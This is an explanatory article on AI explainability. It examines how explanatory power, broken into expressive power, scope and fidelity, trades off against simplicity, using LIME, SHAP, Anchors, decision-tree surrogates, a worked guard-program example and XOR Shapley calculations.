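# Explanatory Power and Simplicity in Explaining an AI System's Decisions

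## What it means to explain an AI system's decision

An explanation of an AI system's decision is an account that helps a person understand why the system gave a certain output for a certain input, or how it behaves in general. Organisations use AI systems to grant loans, recommend medical treatments and allocate donor organs, so many people want explanations, and their needs differ. Explanatory power is the number of questions about the system that an explanation answers correctly. Simplicity is how little effort the explanation takes to understand. Past some point, increasing one usually reduces the other. Losing explanatory power can be serious in safety work, because a detail cut for readability may be the one that describes the accident.

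### Trained models and the people who ask about them

In an older kind of program, a person wrote every instruction, and other people can read them. Most current AI systems are instead built around a trained model, a mathematical function that turns an input (a photograph, a loan application, a typed question) into an output (a label, a score, a reply). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers usually produce this function. They set up a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units, and feed it a very large number of examples. When the network makes mistakes, a training algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, so that it does better. The weights and the other numbers set by training are the model's parameters, which together determine how it responds to any input.

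Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) point out in *Explaining Explanations* that publishing all of a network's parameters and mathematical operations would describe it completely. In a sense this is a perfect explanation, but it is too long for a person to follow. ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to label a single picture. Checking one operation every second would take a person more than three hundred years, and would confirm the arithmetic without showing whether the network had responded to the animal in the picture or to the grass behind it. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) attribute the difficulty of interpreting these numbers to the internal features a deep network builds during training, because nobody knows what those features stand for.

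Which explanation is useful depends on who is asking. A loan applicant whom a bank has turned down wants to know what counted against her. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, quoted in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" when certain decisions based on high-risk systems significantly affect them. A developer wants to find and repair faults. A safety assessor, who judges whether a system is safe enough for a stated use, needs to know how it will behave on inputs that nobody has tried yet. The assessor may also have to rely on the explanation as evidence in an assurance case, a written argument that the system is acceptably safe. *Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, a post on AI assurance, warns that organisations under pressure to comply with transparency rules put charts in their technical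 documents that look like evidence, though nobody has examined what the charts are evidence of.

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, define explanation as dependent on who is asking. Someone who asks why a car is red may want to hear about wavelengths of light or about the owner's taste, and either answer is useless to a person who wanted the other. Besold and Uckelman judge an explanation's power by what it lets its hearer do that she could not do before. Telling a refused applicant that "the algorithm returned a no" gives her a reason of a kind, but nothing she can use. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar point more technically by treating an explanation as a simpler model designed to answer a chosen set of questions about a system. Explanatory power is therefore always relative to a set of questions, and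 an explanation that serves the applicant well may be nearly worthless to the assessor.

### The forms an explanation can take

Feature weights (not to be confused with the weights inside a network) assign each part of the input a number for how much it raised or lowered the output. For images, these are usually shown as a saliency map, which highlights the regions that counted most. Rules give conditions under which the system always, or nearly always, produces the same output. A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to imitate the system and offered as its explanation. Decision trees, in which the reader follows a chain of questions to an answer, are a common choice. A counterfactual describes a small change to the input that would have changed the output. In an example from *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (2025), the bank would have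 approved the loan if the applicant had earned $50,000 instead of $45,000.

Explanations by example point to the training cases that most influenced a decision, or to similar cases. Accounts of a network's inner workings trace which parts carry which information and how they combine to produce the output. Explanations in ordinary language are a few sentences written by either the system itself or a second program.

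These forms overlap. LIME, a widely used method from 2016, produces feature weights by fitting a small surrogate model around one input, so its chart describes the surrogate directly and the system only indirectly. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) separates explanations that name the attributes behind a decision from explanations that show how the system used them. A saliency map only names the attributes, while a decision tree also shows how they were used, because the reader can follow the tests and find the point at which the answer changes. The paper also distinguishes justifying one decision from teaching someone about the system in general. An explanation that justifies a decision well can still teach little about the system.

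### Simple models and simple explanations

Researchers dispute the common claim that choosing an explainable AI model means accepting lower accuracy. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (2025) reports that some expect simpler models to lose accuracy, while others accept the argument in theory but say the loss seldom appears in practice.

Explaining a model that already exists is a different problem, because the explanation does not change the model. A three-line rule describing a network with 50 million parameters leaves the network as accurate, and as dangerous, as it was. Explanations vary in fidelity, the agreement between the explanation's predictions and the system's outputs. A developer can sometimes avoid the problem by replacing the model with one that people can read directly, but an assessor often has to work with the existing model.

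### A guard program

A small invented example shows the trade-off between explanatory power and simplicity more clearly than a real network can. A guard program decides whether a machine may start. It has ten yes/no inputs, A to J, which can combine in 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 ways. The program allows the start when A is yes and refuses it when A is no, but it reverses its answer when B, C, D, E, F and G are all yes. H, I and J make no difference. Suppose nobody has written this rule down, and three colleagues each offer an explanation of the program's decisions.

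The shortest explanation is "It depends on A." It fails only when B to G are all yes. A, H, I and J can still vary, so it is wrong on 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 input combinations, or 1.6 percent of the total. In eight of these, A is yes and the program doesn't start the machine, which is a nuisance. In the other eight, A is no and the machine starts, which is worse because anyone who trusted the explanation would expect it to stay still. The 1.6 percent figure doesn't measure how often the explanation fails in practice, because it counts every combination once, while a factory may meet some daily and others never.

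The second colleague adds the exception: "It depends on A, but if B to G are all yes, the answer is reversed." This explanation is correct on all 1,024 inputs and still fits in a sentence. The third prints the full table, which is just as correct but takes up about twenty pages at fifty rows per page, and a reader could easily miss the sixteen rows where the answer is reversed.

The sentence is as accurate as the table but shorter, because its language can express "but if". A table can't express this, and plain if-then rules do only a little better. Without exceptions, listing all the conditions for starting takes seven rules: six of the type "A is yes and B is no", and one for the case where A is no and B to G are all yes. The same applies to real models. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik built decision trees whose tests could take the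 form "at least two of these three conditions hold", which would otherwise require spelling out every pair. They had found earlier that methods limited to plain "and" rules typically produced rule sets far too complex to follow. But a more expressive language helps only when there is a pattern to describe. If coin tosses had determined the guard program's 1,024 answers, almost certainly no description would be much shorter than the table.

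### From the 1990s to 2018

Besold and Uckelman trace this problem to the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with hand-written if-then rules. In 1983 William Clancey questioned whether the rules of MYCIN, a system for diagnosing bacterial infections, were useful for teaching medicine, even though people could inspect every rule.

In *Trading Accuracy for Simplicity in Decision Trees*, Bohanec and Bratko (1994) calculated how far a completely accurate decision tree could be pruned while keeping a required level of accuracy. One of their examples, which is close to the guard program, classifies chess positions as legal or illegal when the board holds only a White king, a White rook and a Black king, with White to move. There are 262,144 such arrangements. The full tree has eleven end points, or leaves. Pruned to five leaves, it is right on 99.57 percent of positions, and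 pruned to four, on 98.45 percent. The five-leaf tree is wrong only where the White king stands between the rook and the Black king and blocks the attack, because pruning removed this exception to the general rule.

Bohanec and Bratko defend this by citing the computer scientist Donald Knuth's remark that teaching a concept begins with telling the student a lie and refining it afterwards. That is reasonable in a classroom, but an assessor who receives only the pruned tree may never see the refined version.

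The following year Van de Merckt and Decaestecker, in *Multiple-Knowledge Representations in Concept Learning*, proposed that a learning system should keep two versions of what it has learned, a "deep" one for making accurate decisions and a "shallow" one for describing them to people. Their program, GEM, used a neural network to classify cases and then described each region of the network's decisions as a box, a rule in which every measurement lies between two limits. Because the two versions were separate, they could run both on the same cases and measure how much performance was lost in making the description understandable. They tested GEM on 145 diabetes records with five clinical measurements each, using only a small part of the records for training. The network classified 98 percent of cases correctly. The boxes misclassified just 1 percent but left 49 percent undecided. With more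 training data, the undecided share fell to 29 percent.

So a simpler explanation can leave some cases unanswered instead of getting them wrong, and the difference matters a lot for safety. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) makes the same distinction between reducing detail and misrepresenting. "It depends on A" misrepresents sixteen inputs of the guard program. "It depends on A, unless B to G are all yes, in which case ask an engineer" answers no more questions correctly, but it never misleads anyone.

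Craven and Shavlik worked on the same problem in the mid-1990s. Their method, TREPAN, queries a trained network as often as it needs to and grows a tree that imitates the answers. They measured fidelity as the percentage of test cases on which tree and network agree, and it ranged from 85.7 percent on a DNA problem to 95.9 percent on congressional voting records. To keep the trees readable they capped them at fifteen internal questions. LIME later put both concerns into one formula, which *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) gives as

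$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* is the input whose output needs explaining, and *g* is a candidate explanation from a family 𝒢 of simple models. *L* measures how badly *g* disagrees with *f* on inputs near *x*, π<sub>x</sub> defines what counts as near, and Ω measures how complex *g* is. The method picks the candidate with the smallest sum of *L* and Ω. Dropping a feature from the explanation lowers Ω but usually raises *L*, so whoever sets the scale of Ω decides how much more disagreement to accept for a shorter explanation.

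A formula of this kind returns one explanation, with one trade-off between simplicity and explanatory power. Gilpin and colleagues objected to judging methods that way. They wanted researchers to evaluate a method across the range of explanations it can give, from the most interpretable to the most complete. Interpretability is close to simplicity here, and an explanation is more complete when it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations. Their reasons were partly ethical, because people favour simpler descriptions and a researcher who relies on human ratings may end up with explanations that persuade without informing. Gilpin and colleagues consider it fundamentally unethical to win trust with a simplified description whose limits the user cannot understand. In the same year, Weld and Bansal proposed a practical remedy, an interactive explanation that starts short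 and lets the user ask for more detail.

Neither paper proved that the conflict was unavoidable, but later work did. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026), for example, proved that if a system performs well in a complex enough environment, no explanation of it can be both short and exact about everything it does.

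## Explanatory power: what an explanation can state, how far it reaches and how accurate it is

An explanation can fail to answer a question because its language can't express the answer, because it doesn't cover the input in question, or because its answer is wrong. Explanatory power therefore has three parts. Expressive power is what the explanation's language can state, scope is the set of inputs for which the explanation is meant to hold, and fidelity is how closely its predictions match the system's outputs. An explanation can be strong in one part and weak in another. For example, a chart that is accurate about one loan decision may not apply to the next, and a rule that covers every applicant may be wrong about many of them.

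### Expressive power

In 2018, Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec included expressive power in a list of properties for judging explanation methods. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning*, repeats the list and describes expressive power as the language or structure of the explanations a method can generate, such as if-then rules, decision trees, a weighted sum or ordinary sentences. The chapter notes that it isn't clear how to measure every property on the list. Expressive power is hard to measure because there is no obvious scale for comparing a decision tree with a paragraph of English. It is easier to look for questions that explanations in a given language cannot answer.

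*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) compares the features in an explanation to an alphabet and the method that combines them to a grammar. Either can be too limited to explain a decision. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, gives an example of a limited alphabet. LIME explains a model's label for an image by the presence or absence of patches of similar pixels. If a model labels every sepia-toned photograph "retro", LIME can't express the reason, because the tint covers the whole image.

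Feature weights also cannot express some things about how a model behaves, as two very small models show. Each has two inputs, *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub>, which can be 0 or 1. The first model is "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when the inputs differ and 0 when they match. The second outputs 1 − (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2, so each input that is 1 lowers the output by 0.5.

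| *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub> | XOR | 1 − (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both inputs are 1. Both models output 0, and someone asks how much each input contributed. A common answer is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among its players. SHAP, a widely used explanation method, applies it to models. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes SHAP as averaging each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added.

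To calculate a contribution, the method needs a prediction for someone who knows only some of the inputs. Robnik-Šikonja (2018), in *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction*, uses the expected output given the inputs in a set *S*:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\left[f(X)\mid X_i=x_i \text{ for every } i\in S\right]$$

Let all four input combinations be equally likely. Someone who knows neither input expects XOR to output (0 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Learning that *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 leaves two possible outputs, 1 and 0, so the expectation stays at 0.5, and *x*<sub>1</sub> contributes nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, after *x*<sub>2</sub>, it moves the expectation from 0.5 to the actual output of 0. The average over the two orders is

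$$\phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.5-0.5)+(0-0.5)\right]=-0.25$$

The second model also has an expected output of 0.5 at the start. Learning that *x*<sub>1</sub> is 1 leaves the outputs 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25, and learning *x*<sub>2</sub> as well brings the expectation to 0. This gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(0.25-0.5)+(0-0.25)\right]=-0.25$$

The two inputs are interchangeable in each model, so *x*<sub>2</sub> also gets −0.25 and the two charts are identical. But if both inputs change to 0, XOR still outputs 0, while the other model's output rises from 0 to 1. If 1 meant approving a loan, the other model would approve an applicant who had fixed both of the things that counted against her. XOR would refuse her again, because it would approve her only if she had changed exactly one of them.

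Averaging over the orders removes the difference between the two models. In XOR, whichever input comes first contributes 0 and the other contributes −0.5, while in the other model each input contributes −0.25 in either order. *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* discusses a method called Break Down, which reports contributions for a particular order and so would show the difference.

Calculating the weights in another way doesn't remove the problem, because a single number per input can't state that one input's effect depends on another. One of the methods Robnik-Šikonja describes, EXPLAIN, hides one input at a time and records how far the prediction moves. It gives −0.5 to each input of XOR at (1, 1) and −0.25 to each input of the second model, so it distinguishes those two. But it gives the inputs of 2 − (*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>) the same weights as those of XOR. EXPLAIN also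 fails on "or" conditions. If a model outputs 1 when either input is 1, and both are, hiding one doesn't change the prediction, so both get a weight of zero although together they decide the output. Robnik-Šikonja's remedy is to consider every subset of the inputs, which leads back to the Shapley value, and to estimate it by sampling because thirty inputs already have more than a billion subsets.

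*Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules to imitate networks that predict which recipes people prefer. The rules carry penalties that make the trade-offs in a person's taste explicit. The paper contrasts them with methods that only provide importance scores around a single prediction. The richer rule language takes more computing time. The study used ILASP, a slower rule-learning program, because its faster relative, FastLAS, cannot yet learn this kind of rule from examples of people's rankings.

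### What feature weights can reveal about a real model

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a much more general limit on feature attribution, another name for assigning feature weights, than the XOR example shows. XOR with two-valued inputs illustrates the theorem but isn't an instance of it, because the proof covers features that vary continuously, and the researchers say it extends to features with more than a few values.

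The theorem applies to every method with two properties, which SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, both have. The first is completeness. The weights must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline μ:

$$\sum_j \phi_j(x)=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu}\left[f(X)\right]$$

In both small models above, the weights add up to −0.5, which is the output (0) minus the average (0.5). The second property, linearity, requires that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's weight depends only on that feature's own function.

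Now suppose a reader wants to use the weights to decide between two possibilities, say that a higher income would raise an applicant's score or that it would lower it. Let "raise" be the starting hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps this hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the score actually falls, both taken over the worst case among the models in question. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any way of reading the weights satisfies

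$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A reader who ignores the chart and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit, so no way of reading the chart can guarantee her a better result.

The theorem requires that the feature can vary over an interval around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the reader is asking about. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with a simple piecewise-linear shape elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this last condition, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

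The idea behind the proof is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where completeness requires the feature's weight to equal the output minus the baseline average. If an applicant's score is 0.4 and the average is 0.6, her income gets a weight of −0.2. The weight is the same whether the score rises or falls with income near hers, as long as the scores of people with very different incomes keep the average at 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues showed how to produce any weight by adjusting a model in this way far from the input, without changing its behaviour nearby.

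Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the survival measure. That conclusion may be true, but the values alone cannot support it.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so networks trained on real data might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. For twenty examples per dataset, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. They then checked whether a reader could have used the weights to predict the direction of the change in the network's output, or whether the output would change substantially at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the network's behavior near the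 input, including LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

Changing the input and observing the output is a dependable alternative, but it can take many queries. Suppose a 5 percent change in one feature can shift the output by more than 1 percent, and the output cannot change faster than the feature does. By the paper's formula, each random query then has a 40 percent chance of catching the shift, so five queries catch it about 92 percent of the time. With ten features changing together, the same confidence takes roughly 20,000 queries. Because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, the person asking needs to know exactly which question she wants answered.

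### Scope

LIME shows how a method can limit its scope to keep an explanation short. In its formula, *L* is the disagreement between the system *f* and the explanation *g* near the input *x*, and Ω is the penalty for complexity. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, the first term is

$$L(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\left(f(z)-g(z')\right)^2,\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

To calculate it for a text, the program makes many copies of the text with random words missing and runs the system on each. Here *z* is one of these copies and *z*′ is the same copy written as a list of which words are present. The squared difference between *f* and *g* is the error on that copy, and π<sub>x</sub> is the weight given to that error. *D* is the copy's distance from the original, and σ sets the scope, because a copy at distance 0 counts fully, one at distance σ counts 37 percent, and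 one at distance 2σ counts less than 2 percent.

The second term, Ω, is cruder than the formula suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues set it to zero for any explanation with at most *K* features and to infinity for anything longer. LIME therefore caps the length (at ten patches in their image example) and accepts whatever error remains, rather than trading length against fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the system is strongly non-linear even close to the input, and they suggest showing users an estimate of the fit.

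LIME's formula does not reward a wider scope. The same three researchers addressed this in 2018 with Anchors, which explains a decision with a rule such as "if these words are present, the output will almost always be the same". A rule's precision is the share of inputs satisfying it for which the system gives the same output as for the original input. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy it. Anchors looks for the rule with the widest coverage among those whose precision reaches a chosen threshold, often 95 percent. The rule therefore specifies which inputs it applies to, information that LIME's chart lacks.

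A rule that meets the threshold can still have exceptions. In the guard program, where A decides the answer unless B to G are all yes, the rule "A is yes, so the machine starts" has a coverage of 50 percent and a precision of 98.4 percent if all inputs are equally likely. Adding "and B is no" raises the precision to 100 percent but halves the coverage, so a search with a 95 percent threshold would return the shorter rule despite its exceptions. A sampling program may also distort both figures if it generates inputs quite unlike those in the operating distribution, the inputs the system receives in use.

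Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, treat coverage as a third quantity alongside fidelity and complexity. They mainly argue that a surrogate of a given size can imitate a system more closely over a smaller region. For a system with one input *x* and output *x*<sup>2</sup>, the best straight line over the range from 0 to 6 is off by as much as 4.5, while the best line over the range from 2 to 4 is off by at most 0.5. Both lines take two numbers to write down, so narrowing the range to a third of its width reduces the largest error to a ninth without making the surrogate more complex.

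Poyiadzi and colleagues tested the idea on a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. They picked one point, drew circles of different sizes around it, and fitted a simple linear classifier to 2,000 sampled points inside each circle. Fidelity rose as the circles shrank, then levelled off. The first feature's coefficient also changed sign, from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones. Two people asking about the same decision could therefore be told opposite things about whether a feature counted for or against it, only because the radius differed. To rule out a sampling accident, the researchers fitted 500 linear classifiers at each radius, and one coefficient again changed sign as the radius grew.

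An explanation is easiest to make perfectly faithful when it covers only one input. "For this applicant, the answer is no" is always correct and very short, but it doesn't help predict anything else. Poyiadzi and colleagues therefore prefer the wider of two surrogates when fidelity and complexity are equal. They also propose letting the user look at a range of radii, which seems wise because much can depend on the choice of radius.

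The same trade-off occurs with explanations by example. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez had three methods each pick six typical images per digit to explain a network that reads rotated handwritten numerals. One method, K-medoids, chose images that the network classified very reliably, and scored 0.04 on a measure of how badly the examples represent the network's answer. But its examples were the least varied, and someone looking at its 4s might conclude that a 4 needs an open top. Another, ProtoDash, scored a much worse 0.70 but chose more varied images, some of which hinted at digits that the network might confuse. Both methods picked the same number of images, so they differed in how much breadth they gave up for accuracy.

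A wide scope can also conceal differences. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) warns that a global surrogate may smooth over regions where the system behaves differently. It recommends reporting how an explanation defines its neighbourhood, what share of test cases have an acceptable local fit, and where the local and global explanations disagree. Readers rarely get this information, and without a stated boundary they are likely to apply a narrow explanation too widely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) observes that users often assume an explanation of one input also applies to inputs they regard as similar.

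### Fidelity and faithfulness

Researchers measure fidelity by comparing an explanation's outputs with the system's, but some explanations produce no outputs. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of feature weights doesn't, by itself, let anyone predict the system's output for an input. Researchers have to add a procedure, such as keeping the features with large weights, resetting the others to a standard value and running the system again. The fidelity score then depends on the procedure as well as the list.

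An average can also hide disagreements that are concentrated in one group. Subhash and colleagues list "homogeneity" as a separate property, meaning that an explanation is equally good for different groups. A surrogate that agrees with a bank's system on 95 percent of applicants might do far worse for one minority, whose members would then get wrong reasons for their refusals.

Agreement in output also doesn't show that an explanation has found the cause. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays by detecting a watermark that one emergency ward prints on its scans. A developer fits a small decision tree to the network's answers, using features that radiologists recognise, and the tree predicts "pneumonia" whenever there is a shadow on the lung. If every watermarked scan in the test set shows a shadow and no other scan does, the tree and the network always agree. The tree then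 has 100 percent fidelity but is still wrong as an explanation, because a faithful explanation must name what actually produced the output, which here was the watermark. The mistake would show up with the first pneumonia patient at a hospital without watermarks, when the network missed a case that the tree predicted it would catch. A developer could find it sooner by erasing the watermark from a scan and running the network again.

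Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez measured a case in which a fit score was misleading. They trained a decision tree to recognise which of twelve copyists had written a page of the Avila Bible, a twelfth-century manuscript, from ten measurements of the writing. Because the tree's rules were readable, they could compare LIME's explanation with them. They used LIME to explain the tree's attribution of one page to copyist 7, with three versions of the measurements.

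| Version of the measurements | LIME's fit to the tree (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Comparison with the tree's real rules |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.13 | Ranked the right features highest, with the right signs |
| Three values replaced by −10 | 0.39 | Wrong, especially about what counted for or against |
| Values grouped into ranges | 0.09 | Closer to the real rules than the version above |

*R*<sup>2</sup> measures how much of the variation in the tree's output the surrogate reproduces, with 1 as a perfect fit. Choosing among the three by fit would have meant picking the worst one. But all three scores are poor, and they come from one page explained by one method, so we can't tell from them how often such reversals happen.

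The vocabulary makes this confusion more likely. Subhash and colleagues treat fidelity and faithfulness as one property, and Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME's explanations "locally faithful" when they mean that the explanation's outputs agree with the model's near the input. An explanation described as faithful may therefore have been tested only for this agreement.

A different problem can arise when the procedure that turns an explanation into predictions is too complex. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) examines explanations of image classifiers in terms of concepts, such as stripes or wheels. To score one, a researcher fits a surrogate model to reconstruct the classifier's output from the concepts. The paper recommends making this surrogate as simple as possible, because it stands in for the calculation a reader would do in their head. A complicated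 surrogate may reconstruct the output very well using concepts from which a reader could infer almost nothing. The paper also recommends checking the reconstruction for every class, since an explanation could account for the winning class but misrepresent the others.

An explanation with high fidelity may even leave out the reason for using the system. According to *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, if a system is accurate and an explanation has high fidelity to it, the explanation is accurate too. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, shows that this reasoning can mislead. He fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict quantities, and found that surrogates with high fidelity could fail to reproduce the networks' improvement over simpler models. In several cases they predicted worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Similarly, suppose that in a yes/no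 task a network is right on 95 percent of cases and a surrogate agrees with it on 95 percent. If all the disagreements fall on cases that the network got right, the surrogate is right on only 90 percent. If a simpler model could also reach 90 percent, an explanation based on the surrogate would leave out the network's whole advantage.

### The philosophers' account

Philosophers of science have long compared explanations by their "power", often without defining it. In *Dissecting explanatory power*, Ylikoski and Kuorikoski (2010) divide it into five dimensions. An explanation has low sensitivity if it still holds when background conditions change, and it is precise if it specifies sharply what it explains. Factual accuracy is its freedom from idealisation. Degree of integration is how well it connects with other knowledge. For machine learning, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez interpret integration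 as how generally the explanation applies. Cognitive salience is how easily a person can grasp the explanation.

Ylikoski and Kuorikoski judge an explanation in each dimension by the range of what-if questions it lets someone answer and how important those questions are. XOR shows why this test is sensible, because no one can work out from the weights −0.25 and −0.25 what would happen if both inputs were 0, even though the weights look like a full account.

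The dimensions often conflict, as precision does with non-sensitivity. "Her income was too low" may explain why a bank refused an applicant rather than approving her, and would still explain it if her age or postcode had been slightly different. An explanation of why her score was 0.412 rather than 0.415 has to mention every feature that moved it, and the explanation no longer holds if any of them changes slightly. Factual accuracy conflicts with cognitive salience, because ranges and round numbers are easier to take in than exact values. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez describe a similar trade-off when an explanation leaves out features with small effects. It becomes less accurate but simpler and more general, since the omitted features can vary without much effect on the output.

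Ylikoski and Kuorikoski count ease of understanding as part of explanatory power, because they regard understanding as an ability to draw inferences, and people cannot draw inferences from an explanation they cannot follow. This is reasonable for comparing scientific theories. For explanations of an AI system, it is more useful to treat ease of understanding separately and call it simplicity, so that we can ask how much explanatory power is lost by shortening an explanation.

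A bigger difference is that this philosophical work has no dimension for fidelity, as Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez note, because it assumes that the explanations under comparison are true. A philosopher comparing the power of two explanations of a tide has already discarded the false ones. The factual accuracy dimension only covers how far a basically correct explanation has been idealised. Explanations of AI systems are approximations generated by programs, and nobody has checked beforehand whether they are true. The decision tree that wrongly gave lung shadows as the reason would do well on the other dimensions, and its mistake would be harder to notice because the tree is easy to grasp, fits what radiologists know and applies to every scan.

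It is also unsettled whether leaving out detail improves an explanation, even when everything in the explanation is true. In *The Explanatory Virtue of Abstracting Away from Idiosyncratic and Messy Detail*, Clarke argues that philosophers only appear to agree that it does, because they mean four different kinds of abstraction. The reasons for valuing one kind may not apply to another.

### Explanatory virtues for neural networks

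*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts the philosophers' ideas to mechanistic interpretability, the study of the causal processes inside neural networks. It starts from a case in which two research groups examined the same algorithmic task and produced seemingly valid explanations of the same model, but described inconsistent mechanisms. Agreement with the model's outputs couldn't decide between the explanations, and the field had no accepted grounds for preferring one.

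They first set a minimum standard, which partly supplies what the philosophers take for granted. A valid explanation must be about the network itself and refer to things that really exist inside it. It must also trace a chain of causes from start to finish and yield predictions that could turn out false. The tree that gave lung shadows as the reason fails this standard because it describes no part of the network.

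Among the explanations that pass, Ayonrinde and Jaburi look for "explanatory virtues", properties they regard as reliable signs of truth, and they define many of these mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation *E* assigns to the data its makers had when they devised it, and fruitfulness is the probability it assigns to data they hadn't seen. The distinction corresponds to the one between training and test scores in machine learning, and it separates explanations that capture a pattern from those that only record past data.

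Another virtue, co-explanation, rewards an explanation for connecting observations:

$$\text{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{P(x_1\mid E)\cdots P(x_n\mid E)}$$

Suppose two units in a network are each active half the time and, according to an explanation, always active together. The explanation predicts either unit alone no better than a coin toss. But it assigns a probability of 1/2 to both being active, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. The ratio of these probabilities is 2, and its base-2 logarithm gives one bit of co-explanation. Feature weights don't capture this kind of relationship in XOR, where the two inputs together determine the output but neither is informative alone.

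Ayonrinde and Jaburi take a further virtue from the physicist David Deutsch, who holds that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define such an explanation as a local maximum of

$$hv(E)=\log \text{Acc}(E)-k(E)$$

where Acc is accuracy and *k* is complexity. No small edit to the explanation should improve its fit by more than it adds in length. This is close to LIME's objective with the signs reversed, since both reward agreement and charge for complexity. But LIME compares explanations of one decision within a single simple family. The hard-to-vary test asks whether someone could patch a particular explanation to absorb an awkward result, which matters most when its language is flexible enough to fit almost anything.

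These definitions have limits. An explanation's accuracy and fruitfulness can be calculated only if it assigns probabilities to observations, which a saliency map does not do. "Precision" in this framework means how narrowly an explanation confines its predictions, whereas in Anchors it means the share of covered inputs on which the output stays the same. A trained network also need not work in a simple way, even if simplicity is a good guide to truth in physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say the field still needs a clear definition of simplicity. They consider three measures: the number of entities in an explanation, its description length, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. They note that different measures may rank the same explanations differently.

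## Simplicity: few parts, short descriptions and easy reading

Researchers measure an explanation's simplicity by counting its parts or the bits needed to write it down, or by testing how well a person can use it. These measures often agree. A three-line rule, for example, usually has fewer parts, needs fewer bits and is easier to follow than a thirty-line one. When they disagree, an explanation can count as simple by one of the first two measures even though nobody can use it.

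### Counting parts

What counts as a part depends on the form of the explanation. Researchers count the non-zero weights in a chart of feature weights, the examples in an explanation by example, and the rules or conditions in a rule set. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation takes, but they find that the formulas in the literature all measure some kind of size.

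How simple an explanation seems can depend on how its size is measured. For example, a decision tree for the guard program could ask about A first, then about B to G in order until an answer is "no". This tree has 14 leaves, which matters to someone who has to check all of it. Deciding a single case takes at most seven questions, and about three on average if all inputs are equally likely.

Charts of feature weights raise a similar problem. Subhash and colleagues describe a measure based on entropy, which takes each weight's share *p<sub>i</sub>* of the total, ignoring plus and minus signs, and calculates

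$$-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is low when a few features dominate. A chart with three equal weights has an entropy of 1.10. A chart with ten weights, one at 91 percent of the total and the others at 1 percent each, has an entropy of 0.50. The ten-weight chart is therefore simpler by entropy, even though it has more weights. Subhash and colleagues concede that entropy may not match how people think about complexity.

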